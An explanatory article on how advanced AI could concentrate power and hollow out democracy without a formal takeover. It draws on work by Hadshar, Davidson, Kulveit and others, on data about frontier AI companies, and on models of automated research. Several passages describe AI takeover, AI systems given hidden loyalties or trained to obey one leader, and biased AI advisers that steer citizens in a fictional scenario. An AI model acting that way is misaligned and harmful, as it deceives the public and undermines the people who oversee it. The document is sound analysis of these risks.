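# Concentration of power through advanced AI, and whether it could change how countries are governed without a takeover

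## What it means for power to concentrate without a takeover

Power concentrates when a small group gains unchecked control over decisions that many people previously shared. AI researchers worry about this mainly because of transformative AI, meaning AI that can do so much human work that it changes the economy and politics on the scale of the industrial revolution. Whoever directs such systems could act on a very large scale without many other people's help. Some of the literature deals with takeovers, in which people or AI systems abruptly and illegitimately seize control of a state or the world. Other work examines whether a few people could come to run a country while its constitution stays in force and its elections take place on schedule.

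Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the Forethought institute in Oxford, described how power could concentrate in a future United States without a takeover in a March 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, Americans still vote, but small groups inside the parties pick the candidates with the help of AI systems that large technology companies run. These systems favour candidates who approve of what the companies are doing. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete over how much the state will pay people, and the one who offers the most wins. Voters are getting richer and go along with this. A handful of oligarchs settle foreign policy, decide what gets investment, and shape what people hear and believe.

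Hadshar offered this picture in reply to her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, who could not see why a society that had spent decades fighting over the right to vote would give it up just because the economy had changed. Hadshar agreed that it probably would not. In her account, nobody has to take the vote away, because democracy can collapse in spirit without collapsing in form. Qureshi's summary of the conversation describes law, elections, public pressure and the threat of strikes as all surviving on paper but no longer having much effect. The picture is an illustration to which Hadshar attached no probability, and it assumes a lot, including an economy in which human work has no value.

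### Formal and effective power

The idea that power can concentrate without a takeover depends on distinguishing formal power, the legal right to decide, from effective power, the ability to determine the outcome in practice. There is some gap between the two in every state. Hadshar's example of a wide gap is Russia, which holds elections but does not have a democratic government.

The gap usually has limits, partly because power comes in several kinds. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, by a member of the research group EuroSafeAI, uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of the sources of power into ideological, economic, military and political. People can convert one kind into another, as when a businessman funds a politician, but they tend to do so inefficiently. A powerful FBI official, for example, may struggle to become rich or famous. Hadshar expects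 AI to make at least one conversion much easier. Today, a billionaire who wants a lot of work done has to find skilled people willing to do it, and organisations stop getting more efficient beyond a certain size. With AI workers, the billionaire could buy more copies, at least until computing power ran short. Ordinary people would lose leverage, meaning the things they can withhold (work, taxes, obedience, votes) to make the powerful take account of them.

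A change in how a country is governed needs a careful definition if the text of its constitution stays the same. Three things seem worth checking.

One way to judge who holds power is to see whose preferences predict decisions. This only works when preferences differ, because if oligarchs and voters want the same policy, you can't tell from its adoption who is in charge. Even then the test can mislead, because power can also work by shaping what people want, as the political theorist Steven Lukes pointed out long before modern AI. In Hadshar's account, the oligarchs influence what voters believe, so policy might closely track public opinion even though the public isn't governing.

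Another test is whether anyone can remove the people who actually decide. If voters can dismiss a president but have no control over the company executives whose systems chose the candidates, they have kept only a formal power of removal.

The last is whether people can contest a decision after it is made, through the courts, the press, a rival firm or a strike. Hadshar's notes, *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, build on ideas from the researcher Nora Ammann and sort the existing checks into three kinds. Formal checks include law and elections. Checks on hard power exist because capital, armed force and the ability to earn money are all somewhat spread out. Soft checks include access to information. Hadshar thinks that losing one kind makes the others easier to erode. A court order, for instance, has less effect when the party that ignores it also controls most of the money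 and the news.

*Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's longer treatment of the subject for 80,000 Hours (April 2025, updated December 2025), uses a fictional scenario to show what failing these tests might look like. In 2029 a company named Apex AI builds systems that do AI research as well as human scientists can. The US government, afraid of China, consolidates the country's AI development under an Oversight Council. Apex secures three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president then proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival that would give one owner 60 per cent of the computing power behind US AI systems. The council's models forecast economic collapse and a Chinese lead if the merger fails. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers, most of which the merging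 companies built, and are told that the merger serves the national interest, and the president's proposal is quietly dropped.

The president in this story stays in office but no longer makes the decisions. Nobody outside Apex can contest the forecasts, because the council's systems all run on Apex's architecture and less advanced models cannot detect the forecasts' bias. By 2035 the executives are strong enough to seize the council outright but do not need to.

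### Who ends up in control, and how fast

Discussions of AI risk often treat two largely independent questions as one: whether a few people or the AI systems themselves end up in control, and whether control changes hands abruptly or gradually. Combining the answers gives four possible outcomes.

| | A few people in control | AI systems in control |
|---|---|---|
| **Abruptly** | AI-assisted coup: a small group uses AI to seize a state | AI takeover: AI systems seize power for themselves |
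| **Gradually** | Gradual human concentration: institutions survive while a few people come to make the decisions that matter | Gradual disempowerment: people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any single seizure |

AI takeover is the sudden form of loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of everyone responsible for them and people cannot correct them. Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote the main report on AI-assisted coups, and Davidson discussed it at length in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Jan Kulveit, Nora Ammann and others introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" in a paper. Hadshar's future United States belongs in the lower left cell, and Apex mostly does too.

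The borders are not firm. In her notes, Hadshar prefers a different vertical axis, which separates concentration that some actor consciously tries to bring about from concentration that emerges from competition nobody planned. She points out that this distinction does not line up with speed. A cabal of politicians might follow a ten-year plan to turn a democracy into a dictatorship, which would be slow but deliberate. Companies might release extremely persuasive AI before anyone has built defences against it, because each fears falling behind, and most people could lose control over events within months without anyone having intended it. She expects most real cases to mix deliberate effort with unplanned competition.

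Concentration of power "without a takeover" excludes an abrupt seizure, but ambitious people can still play a large part in it. Elected leaders usually drive democratic backsliding, the step-by-step weakening of democratic institutions, and they often use legal means. Hadshar concedes in her profile that the line between backsliding and a coup by a sitting head of state is "blurry and political".

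The distinction between power held by people and power held by AI systems is not firm either. Hadshar says she limits her work to human power for analytical convenience, and that she does not find it obvious that concentrated human power is better than concentrated AI power. She also distinguishes concentration from a shift in who holds power. If power passed to a great many AI systems, people would lose it without it becoming concentrated.

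Davidson doubts that many distinct scenarios belong in the lower right cell. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, he argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals other than those its makers or users intend) or leave some people in charge. He reasons that even if wages vanish, people will still own the capital and receive the income from it. He also argues that officials and company heads with truthful AI advisers would see their displacement coming, and that there are few enough of them to coordinate against it. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans with well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. If he is right, much of what people call gradual disempowerment belongs one cell to the left.

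### Moderate and extreme concentration

Moderate concentration has many precedents. Hadshar notes that the printing press helped move power from the church towards city merchants, and factory machines moved it from landowners to capitalists. Power also concentrates without new technology. Dartmouth's *Checks and Balances In the U.S. Body Politic* (2026), an account of a campus event with the legal commentators David French and Sarah Isgur, describes 25 years in which the US presidency grew more powerful and Congress became less able to check it. This is commentary, not measurement, but it describes a shift in effective power without a coup. Papazyan (2026), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, observes that power and resources have been concentrating within major nations, and models power as an asset that raises its holder's chance of winning conflicts over resources. On that assumption,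 an early advantage can help its holder gain further advantages, with or without AI.

Power is now distributed very unequally, though still far from the extreme. According to Hadshar's profile, the three richest men together own about $1 trillion, and nearly six billion people live under governments that do not hold free and fair elections. But more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no country earns much more than a quarter of world output. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about $680 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of a world economy of $110 trillion. This overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes what it pays its suppliers, and gross domestic product does not count those payments twice.

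Hadshar uses "extreme concentration" to mean that a handful of people have the power to make all the important decisions about the future. No institution has that much power today, including the most powerful government, so a successful coup in one country would still fall far short of it. The way a country is governed could change with much less concentration. Hadshar allows for milder outcomes in which a fairly broad set of organisations become the new powers and elections stop mattering much. Several hundred executives and officials could hollow out a democracy in this way without any of them coming close to ruling the world.

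She fears extreme concentration because she expects AI eventually to do most or all human work. If AI stayed at its current level for ever, she said in the interview, recorded in December 2025, she would worry only about moderate concentration, within the range that history has already seen. Until now, anyone who wanted to stage a coup, invade a country or run Amazon (which employs 1.5 million people) has needed many others to cooperate, and that has limited what a small group could do against everyone else's wishes. If AI removed that need, it would also remove the limit.

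When this might happen is very uncertain. In a survey the profile cites, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that all occupations would be fully automated only by 2116. Historical precedent cannot settle the matter either, because Hadshar claims that the precedents will stop applying.

### Three routes, and a disagreement about them

Hadshar's profile names three ways in which power could become extremely concentrated.

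In a *power grab*, people use AI to help them seize existing institutions. A head of state might have military systems trained to obey him personally, or a company might build hidden loyalties into the systems it sells to governments.

Economic forces could concentrate power without anyone seizing it. If AI companies came to provide most of a government's revenue, the government would lose its self-interested reason to look after its citizens. More speculatively, a company or country with a monopoly on the best AI might grow until it was richer than the rest of the world combined.

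Hadshar uses the term *epistemic interference* for anything that damages people's ability to understand what is happening and act together in their own interest. Secrecy, biased AI advisers and personalised persuasion campaigns would all cause such damage. The speed of change alone might also cause it, even if nobody intended to confuse anyone. She considers this the least studied of the routes and doubts that it would produce extreme concentration of power on its own.

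She worries most about wealth, power grabs and public confusion combining. Wealth buys political influence, which makes a power grab easier. Control of a government or a leading company brings more wealth and more influence over information, and a confused public doesn't resist either the concentration of wealth or the power grab. An abrupt seizure of power may therefore come at the end of a gradual process, when most of the change in effective power has already happened.

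Hadshar and Davidson disagree about how central power grabs are, but less than their choice of subjects suggests. Davidson accepts that elites could let markets, competition and cultural change disempower everyone else without anyone setting out to seize power, and he calls this an importantly different route from a coup. He worries more about coups because they would concentrate power further. In 80,000 Hours' interview with him on AI-enabled human power grabs, he added that military coups have been common when people could get away with them, and that democracy is historically the exception. He also argues that by the time a coup becomes apparent it may be too late to respond, whereas people could study a gradual process as it unfolded and use better AI to deal with it, so much of the work on gradual risks can wait.

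Hadshar takes coups seriously. She began her profile as an article about them, but widened it partly because she had come to care more about other ways power could concentrate, and partly because talk of coups seemed likely to divide people along political lines. She thinks a power grab may come late, when the world has changed so much that safeguards designed for today's US government would no longer be relevant. Some new organisation of people and AI systems might carry it out. She would rather protect public understanding first, since that helps against every route to concentrated power, but she says she is very uncertain about priorities.

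Davidson's case for waiting depends on people recognizing a slow change while they can still do something about it. Epistemic interference may keep them from recognizing it, and the loss of leverage may leave them unable to act once they do. Hadshar thinks that even today's elites might struggle to tell ordinary collusion and corruption from a change that would permanently take away their power.

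## How few actors control frontier AI, and whether their lead would grow

Hadshar and Davidson both assume that a small group will have much better AI than everyone else and will keep that advantage long enough to use it. Only a few companies matter at each stage of the AI industry today, but they differ from stage to stage, and the leading models are close in quality. One developer could gain a large lead if AI became good enough at AI research. Economists and AI researchers still disagree about whether that is happening.

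### From chips to customers

Chip-making has the narrowest bottlenecks. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make most of the world's most advanced processors, and Nvidia, in California, designs most of the ones AI developers buy. Any of the three could delay a frontier developer, meaning a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. But they depend on one another, and on governments that can restrict what they export.

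A developer with more AI chips than its rivals can lose that lead quickly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that bought no chips for a year would lose about 70 per cent of its share. Keeping its share therefore takes constant spending, and most of the money comes from outside investors rather than revenue.

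Private companies own most of the large data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that companies' share of the computing power in its sample rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in early 2025, and that about three quarters of the total was in the United States. These shares are rough because the sample covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity.

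Companies also produced over 90 per cent of notable models in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The most capable models have become the least transparent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest systems.

Figures on customers are weaker evidence, because many come from people with a financial stake. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm with a large investment in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic took 40 per cent of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Even if the estimate is right, it is old by the industry's standards and leaves out consumers, among whom the order may differ. Share of spending is also a poor measure of how much businesses depend on a supplier,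 because a supplier has little power over a business that can switch quickly.

### Who decides inside the companies

These companies employ thousands of people, but very few can decide what to build, who gets it and when. Their legal arrangements differ. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, a non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them, although it owned only about a quarter of the shares at the time. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

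Founders have more control at other AI companies. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta with a small minority of the shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have roughly half the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google. Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX. Outside shareholders who dislike what these men do with AI can sell their shares, but can't easily overrule the founders.

Formal rights can also fail when someone tries to use them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had the right to do. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. The employees prevailed because OpenAI would have been worth little without them. An executive whose AI systems did most of the research would have less to fear from a walkout.

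Governments can override all these people in some matters. The US president can use the Defense Production Act to make companies put government orders first, and the US government can block chip exports or sue to break up a monopoly. Chinese law requires organisations to help the state's intelligence services. Using such powers requires officials who understand what a company has built, and companies disclose less about that than they used to.

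### Close rivals, on the public evidence

Public comparisons show no company far ahead of the others. The Arena leaderboard asks people to compare two anonymous answers and turns their votes into ratings like those of chess players. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53 per cent of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek, at 1,424, would win about 39 per cent of comparisons with Anthropic.

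No single model stays on top for long. R&D World reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. By 7 September, Artificial Analysis had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with it, and by the end of the month another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, was ahead of both.

Developers who follow the leaders can match an existing model with less computing power than it first took. Cunningham and colleagues review estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality falls to a third each year, and perhaps to a tenth if every kind of improvement counts. If it falls to a third each year, matching today's best model in three years would take one twenty-seventh of the computing power needed now. But developers of leading models have increased their training compute four- to fivefold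 a year since 2010, so staying at the front takes more computing power each year.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and alter them, make imitation easier still. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they matched the best closed models about three months later on average. The gap may have grown since it was narrowest. Stanford HAI puts the best closed model's lead at 3.3 per cent in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. If the 3.3 per cent is a percentage of the Arena rating, the lead is about 50 points, which is small but enough that people would prefer the closed model 57 per cent of the time.

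Preference votes may understate the differences that matter for power, since most people don't ask a chatbot to do anything very hard. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reported 52.6 per cent for Fable 5.1 against 22.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These are Anthropic's own figures, and OpenAI released the stronger Astra two days later. Still, Anthropic's score more than doubled in one release, from 24.7 per cent for its previous Fable model.

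The leaderboards also rank only what developers let outsiders test. Hadshar points out in a profile for 80,000 Hours that companies already use some models internally without releasing them. Access could narrow further if models became more dangerous or competition weakened. For example, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "critical" cyber capability, the top level in its own risk framework. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capability. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

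OpenAI has a reasonable motive for limiting access, because a model that can break into well-defended computers is dangerous if many people can use it. It also plans to widen access. Until it does, a private company chooses who has a capability that most governments would like to have, and Astra's public ranking is a poor measure of how far ahead the people with access are.

OpenAI's staff probably had a head start as well. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that spending on AI by OpenAI's researchers rose steeply from late July 2026, and guessed that this was when they got the model later released as Astra. If he is right, they had it about five weeks before the first customers did. Five weeks is a short lead in most industries, but it may be a long one in AI, depending on what the researchers could do with the model.

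### How automated research could widen a lead

Human researchers spread knowledge by changing jobs, publishing papers and talking to each other, and a company that falls behind can hire some of them. Training more of them takes decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and argue that AI's contribution is growing hundreds of times faster. If AI systems could do the research, a developer with better AI would also have better researchers, which would build even better AI. Many people expect this loop to cause an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period of very fast progress in which AI systems develop better successors.

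The loop doesn't automatically increase the leader's relative advantage. Suppose two developers follow the same path, with one three months behind the other. Let x be the level of their technology, measured for instance by how efficiently their algorithms use computing power. If x grows in proportion to itself (dx/dt = ax), growth is exponential and the ratio between leader and follower stays constant. With a = 1 per year and a lag of 0.25 years, the leader's level is always e^0.25, or about 1.28, times the follower's.

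Now suppose that higher levels raise the growth rate, so that dx/dt = ax^(1+b), with b above 0. The leader is always further along the curve, where growth is faster, so the ratio of its level to the follower's rises. With a = b = 1 and a starting level of 1, the leader's level is 1/(1 − t) and the follower's is 1/(1.25 − t).

| Time in years | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Ratio under exponential growth |
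|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 2.86 | 3.50 | 1.28 |

If b is below 0, later progress gets harder and the ratio shrinks towards 1. Everything therefore turns on the sign of b.

Under the formula, the leader's level becomes infinite after one year, which is impossible, so growth must slow before then. The follower stays exactly three months behind. If progress stops at level 10, the follower reaches that level at t = 1.15 and the two end up equal. A widening ratio makes the leader far superior, but only briefly unless the leader acts on that advantage.

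In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson suggests how the first company to automate AI research might extend its lead. It might use that lead to attract investment and buy up most of the world's AI chips. It might also lobby for rules that suit it, or even sabotage its rivals with cyber attacks. Each of these would lengthen its rivals' lag, which the simple model holds fixed.

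### Evidence on whether the loop exists

Anthropic published the most direct measurement in September 2026. Its R&D Automation Index rates research tasks on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to AI working with no human in the loop. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time.

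Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages of July 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and AI systems carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The ratings are hardly independent, since the company's own model was assessing its own importance. More fundamentally, the index measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes.

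By mid-2026 Claude wrote 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review of the code had become the bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if AI does four fifths of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job gets done only five times as fast.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. In the chart that Willison discusses, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. A company wouldn't spend that much on something useless, but the chart doesn't show how much sooner OpenAI's next model will arrive.

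Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in researchers, chips or other outside inputs. In their simplest model, this happens if a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1 per cent. Past studies of industries from farming to semiconductors put the figure well below 1 per cent, because good ideas get harder to find. AI adds a second way for improvements to speed up progress, since better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms.

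They multiply three quantities along that path, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

- The return to research compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so this comes out at about 1.
- The effect of better algorithms on capability is about 6.5, on a scale built from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results.
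- The effect of capability on research effort is almost unknown.

For the product to exceed 1, the unknown quantity has to be more than 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. The best available evidence comes from Anthropic's engineers, who reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up programming at all. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold, and the authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

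The result is sensitive to its inputs. One estimate listed in the paper puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year rather than threefold. If only that input changes, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already sustain itself. A survey by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, points the other way. Technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a substantial acceleration cannot be ruled out. It also expects the effect to strengthen as models improve, so a result below the threshold now is weak evidence about next year.

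In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines Anthropic's own assessment of the risk from automated research, METR warns that people answer self-report surveys unreliably. Such surveys are therefore a poor basis for judging this risk. METR adds that AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it, so it would be a mistake to wait for full automation as the sign of danger.

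Several things could still weaken the loop. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks low-hanging fruit, so its early successes are weak evidence that it can solve harder problems. Some algorithms are also close to their limits. If a piece of software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, no amount of AI research can make it more than twice as fast. Experiments also need computing power. About 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs, so even if a developer had a million brilliant AI researchers, most of them might have to wait for chips. Owning chips would then matter more, and a rival with more chips could stay competitive with slightly worse models.

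Expert forecasts also disagree. In 2025 METR asked specialists and experienced forecasters how likely it was that the pace of AI progress, measured by effective computing power, would triple by 2029. The median specialist said 20 per cent and the median forecaster 8 per cent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. He may know more than the forecasters did, but his company would profit from people believing it. The forecasts are also about slightly different things, since an AI system could build its successor without doing so any faster than people do.

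A lead could grow without any of this, because better models bring in revenue and investment that a company can spend on more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues think it self-evident that this is already happening to individual companies. They also warn that fast progress could turn small differences in skill between companies into very large differences in what they can do, and could give political elites a temporary surge of effective power that they could use to capture institutions. Even a brief surge could change how a country is governed.

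### Outgrowing the world

At the extreme, a growing lead could result in Hadshar's speculative case, where one actor is richer than everyone else combined. If a company or country started with 1 per cent of world output, more than any company has now, and doubled its output every year while the rest of the world grew by 5 per cent, the ratio of its output to everyone else's would start at 1 to 99 and rise by a factor of 2/1.05 each year. The company or country would account for half of world output in a little over seven years and 90 per cent in ten and a half.

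Nothing on that scale has ever grown so fast. Davidson's earlier report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), notes that income per head in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, and counts anything above 30 per cent a year as explosive growth. At that rate, the same actor would need more than 21 years to reach half. Davidson argues that growth could be much faster because AI and robots can build more AI and robots, so that output turns into extra workers. He acknowledges that most economists expect no great acceleration.

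The industrial revolution is a precedent for uneven growth. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during it. If the ratio of American to foreign output rose eightfold, the United States would go from about a quarter of world output to about 70 per cent. Countries that fall behind don't always catch up later. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* puts Britain's income per head at about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and about 25 times today.

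The arithmetic leaves out several things, starting with trade. If larger economies grow faster, a country's growth depends on the size of its whole trading bloc. The United States alone couldn't outgrow the other countries if they traded freely with one another, because they would start with 75 per cent of world output. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. A bloc's members would also have reason to hesitate, because if 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can then do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology, or a single government able to stop anyone from splitting off, might overcome this.

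Physical inputs are a bigger obstacle for a company. Even if it owned nearly all the world's useful AI labour, it might still need factories, mines and power stations. Davidson estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that acquired $1 trillion of it would have to double its holding nine times to overtake everyone else. To do so within nine months, before rivals caught up in AI, it would need machines that could copy themselves every month. Davidson originally thought this unlikely, estimating a doubling time of about a year just after AI matches people at most work. At that pace, nine doublings would take nine years. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible, because the company might by then have gone through an intelligence explosion and have far better technology.

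Davidson worries most about imitation. The weakest part of the seven-year calculation is its assumption that everyone else grows by only 5 per cent a year. If copied technology let them grow by 50 per cent a year, the leader would need 16 years, and if they doubled every year, as the leader does, its share would never rise. Copying is often easy. He observes that OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, helped others to build similar systems. Customers can train their own models on the answers they buy, and engineers can take a robot apart to see how it works. Selling AI services also spreads know-how. For example, an American AI system might tell workers in Germany how to build better robots in German factories, leaving Germany with the robots.

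One reader disputed this in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. The commenter argued that secrets leak through people, so a company that had replaced its researchers with AI would have no staff to bribe, poach or blackmail. In the commenter's view, even a small country with a long enough head start could then outgrow the rest, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The commenter may be right about leaks from inside a laboratory, but replacing researchers with AI would do much less to stop customers from copying products they have already bought.

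Governments could also step in, a possibility that Davidson deliberately leaves out of his analysis of countries. A state would have strong national security reasons to stop a company from building an industrial base larger than its own. Companies can also face local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

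To keep its technology at home, the leading country would have to forbid its companies to make sales that they badly want to make. Davidson doubts that the United States as it is now could coordinate well enough to do that. He thinks a small group might manage it after a coup, if obedient AI systems ran the government and much of the economy. An alliance of democracies might also manage it by extending today's export controls on chips. If the leader then claimed most of the resources of space while it was ahead, it could keep its share even after others caught up in technology.

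## Why governments need their citizens, and what automation could change

If a small group had much better AI than everyone else, how it treated other people would depend partly on what it needed from them. Today's governments need their citizens' work, taxes and military service, which gives citizens leverage. If AI removed that need, people's rights would depend on law, habit and the goodwill of the people in charge.

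### The argument in steps

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a detailed version of this argument. In their view, people keep a state working in their interest partly by explicit means, such as voting, and partly because the state can't function without them. They suspect that this dependence may matter more than the vote, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a state without it. Their reasoning about the state comes down to four steps:

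1. States depend on their citizens for work, taxes and military service.
2. Citizens can withhold these things, so rulers have reason to educate them, protect them and give them a say.
3. AI that could do nearly all human work would end the dependence.
4. Rulers would then have much less reason to respect citizens' rights, and would lose less by eroding them.

There is some historical evidence that states became more responsive because they depended on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced inclusive institutions to rulers' reliance on their people. They add that governments had reason to build schools when they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even dictators need people to staff the security services, and those people can refuse orders. Most of the disagreement is over the political question of whether rulers will stop respecting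 rights once they no longer need to, rather than the technical question of whether AI can replace nearly all human work.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay well off through shares, state benefits or a basic income, but lose influence over the economy and the state. Crime may fall and public services may improve. Politicians still pass laws, but AI systems draft them, advise on which to pass and explain what they mean. In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

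The relative form resembles the future United States that Hadshar describes, except that in her version oligarchs make the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think politicians could lose influence along with voters, so it may be unclear whether anyone has gained it. Citizens are in much the same position in both cases, because they can no longer penalize whoever governs them.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. They argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. Technology companies give their engineers free meals and laundry because those engineers could leave for a competitor. States build schools and courts partly because educated people with secure property pay more tax. If AI earned the money, looking after people would bring a much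 smaller return.

*The Intelligence Curse* compares the effect of AI to the resource curse, the claim that states that live on resource revenue instead of taxes on citizens tend to be less democratic. It gives two reasons to expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run the government and the army, whereas AI could eventually replace them too. Oil also runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop the rest of the economy.

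Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist incentives for a long time, but they think incentives usually win in the end. Part of their evidence is the ancient shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantry armies, and according to *The Intelligence Curse* power became less centralised and economic inequality fell. The example suggests that military technology can change who matters to a ruler. But such changes took a very long time, so they are weak evidence about whether a modern democracy would change within a few decades.

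### Why elites extended the vote

In 1831 Britain was an oligarchy, and by 1928 all adults could vote. Many of the new voters were poor and had an interest in taxing the rich, yet the rich agreed to let them vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich did so to avoid a revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform, told parliament that its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

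Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich gave the poor the vote instead of money because the poor would not have believed that payments would last. In their account, the poor could threaten a revolution only at certain times, and the payments would have stopped when the danger passed. The vote was a more credible promise because the elite could not easily take it back.

A numerical version of their model makes the logic clearer. Suppose a poor person earns 25 a year without help, 55 with as much redistribution as the economy can bear, and 45 after a revolution, which destroys part of the country's wealth. Let q be the probability that the poor are able to revolt in any given year, and suppose that everyone values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. If the rich pay up only in dangerous years, the poor get 55 now, and in each later year they get 55 with probability q and 25 otherwise.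 This year has a weight of one tenth and all later years together have a weight of nine tenths, so the offer is worth

0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × (55q + 25(1 − q)) = 28 + 27q

a year on average. It beats a revolution, at 45, only if q is above about 0.63. If q is lower, the rich have to concede the vote, which is worth 55 a year because the poor majority will then set taxes for good.

Oddly, this means that a group able to threaten revolution nearly all the time gets welfare payments rather than the vote, because the elite's promise to keep paying is believable for as long as the threat lasts. Acemoglu and Robinson think this fits nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe and created a welfare state without giving workers effective power. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and gave more people the vote.

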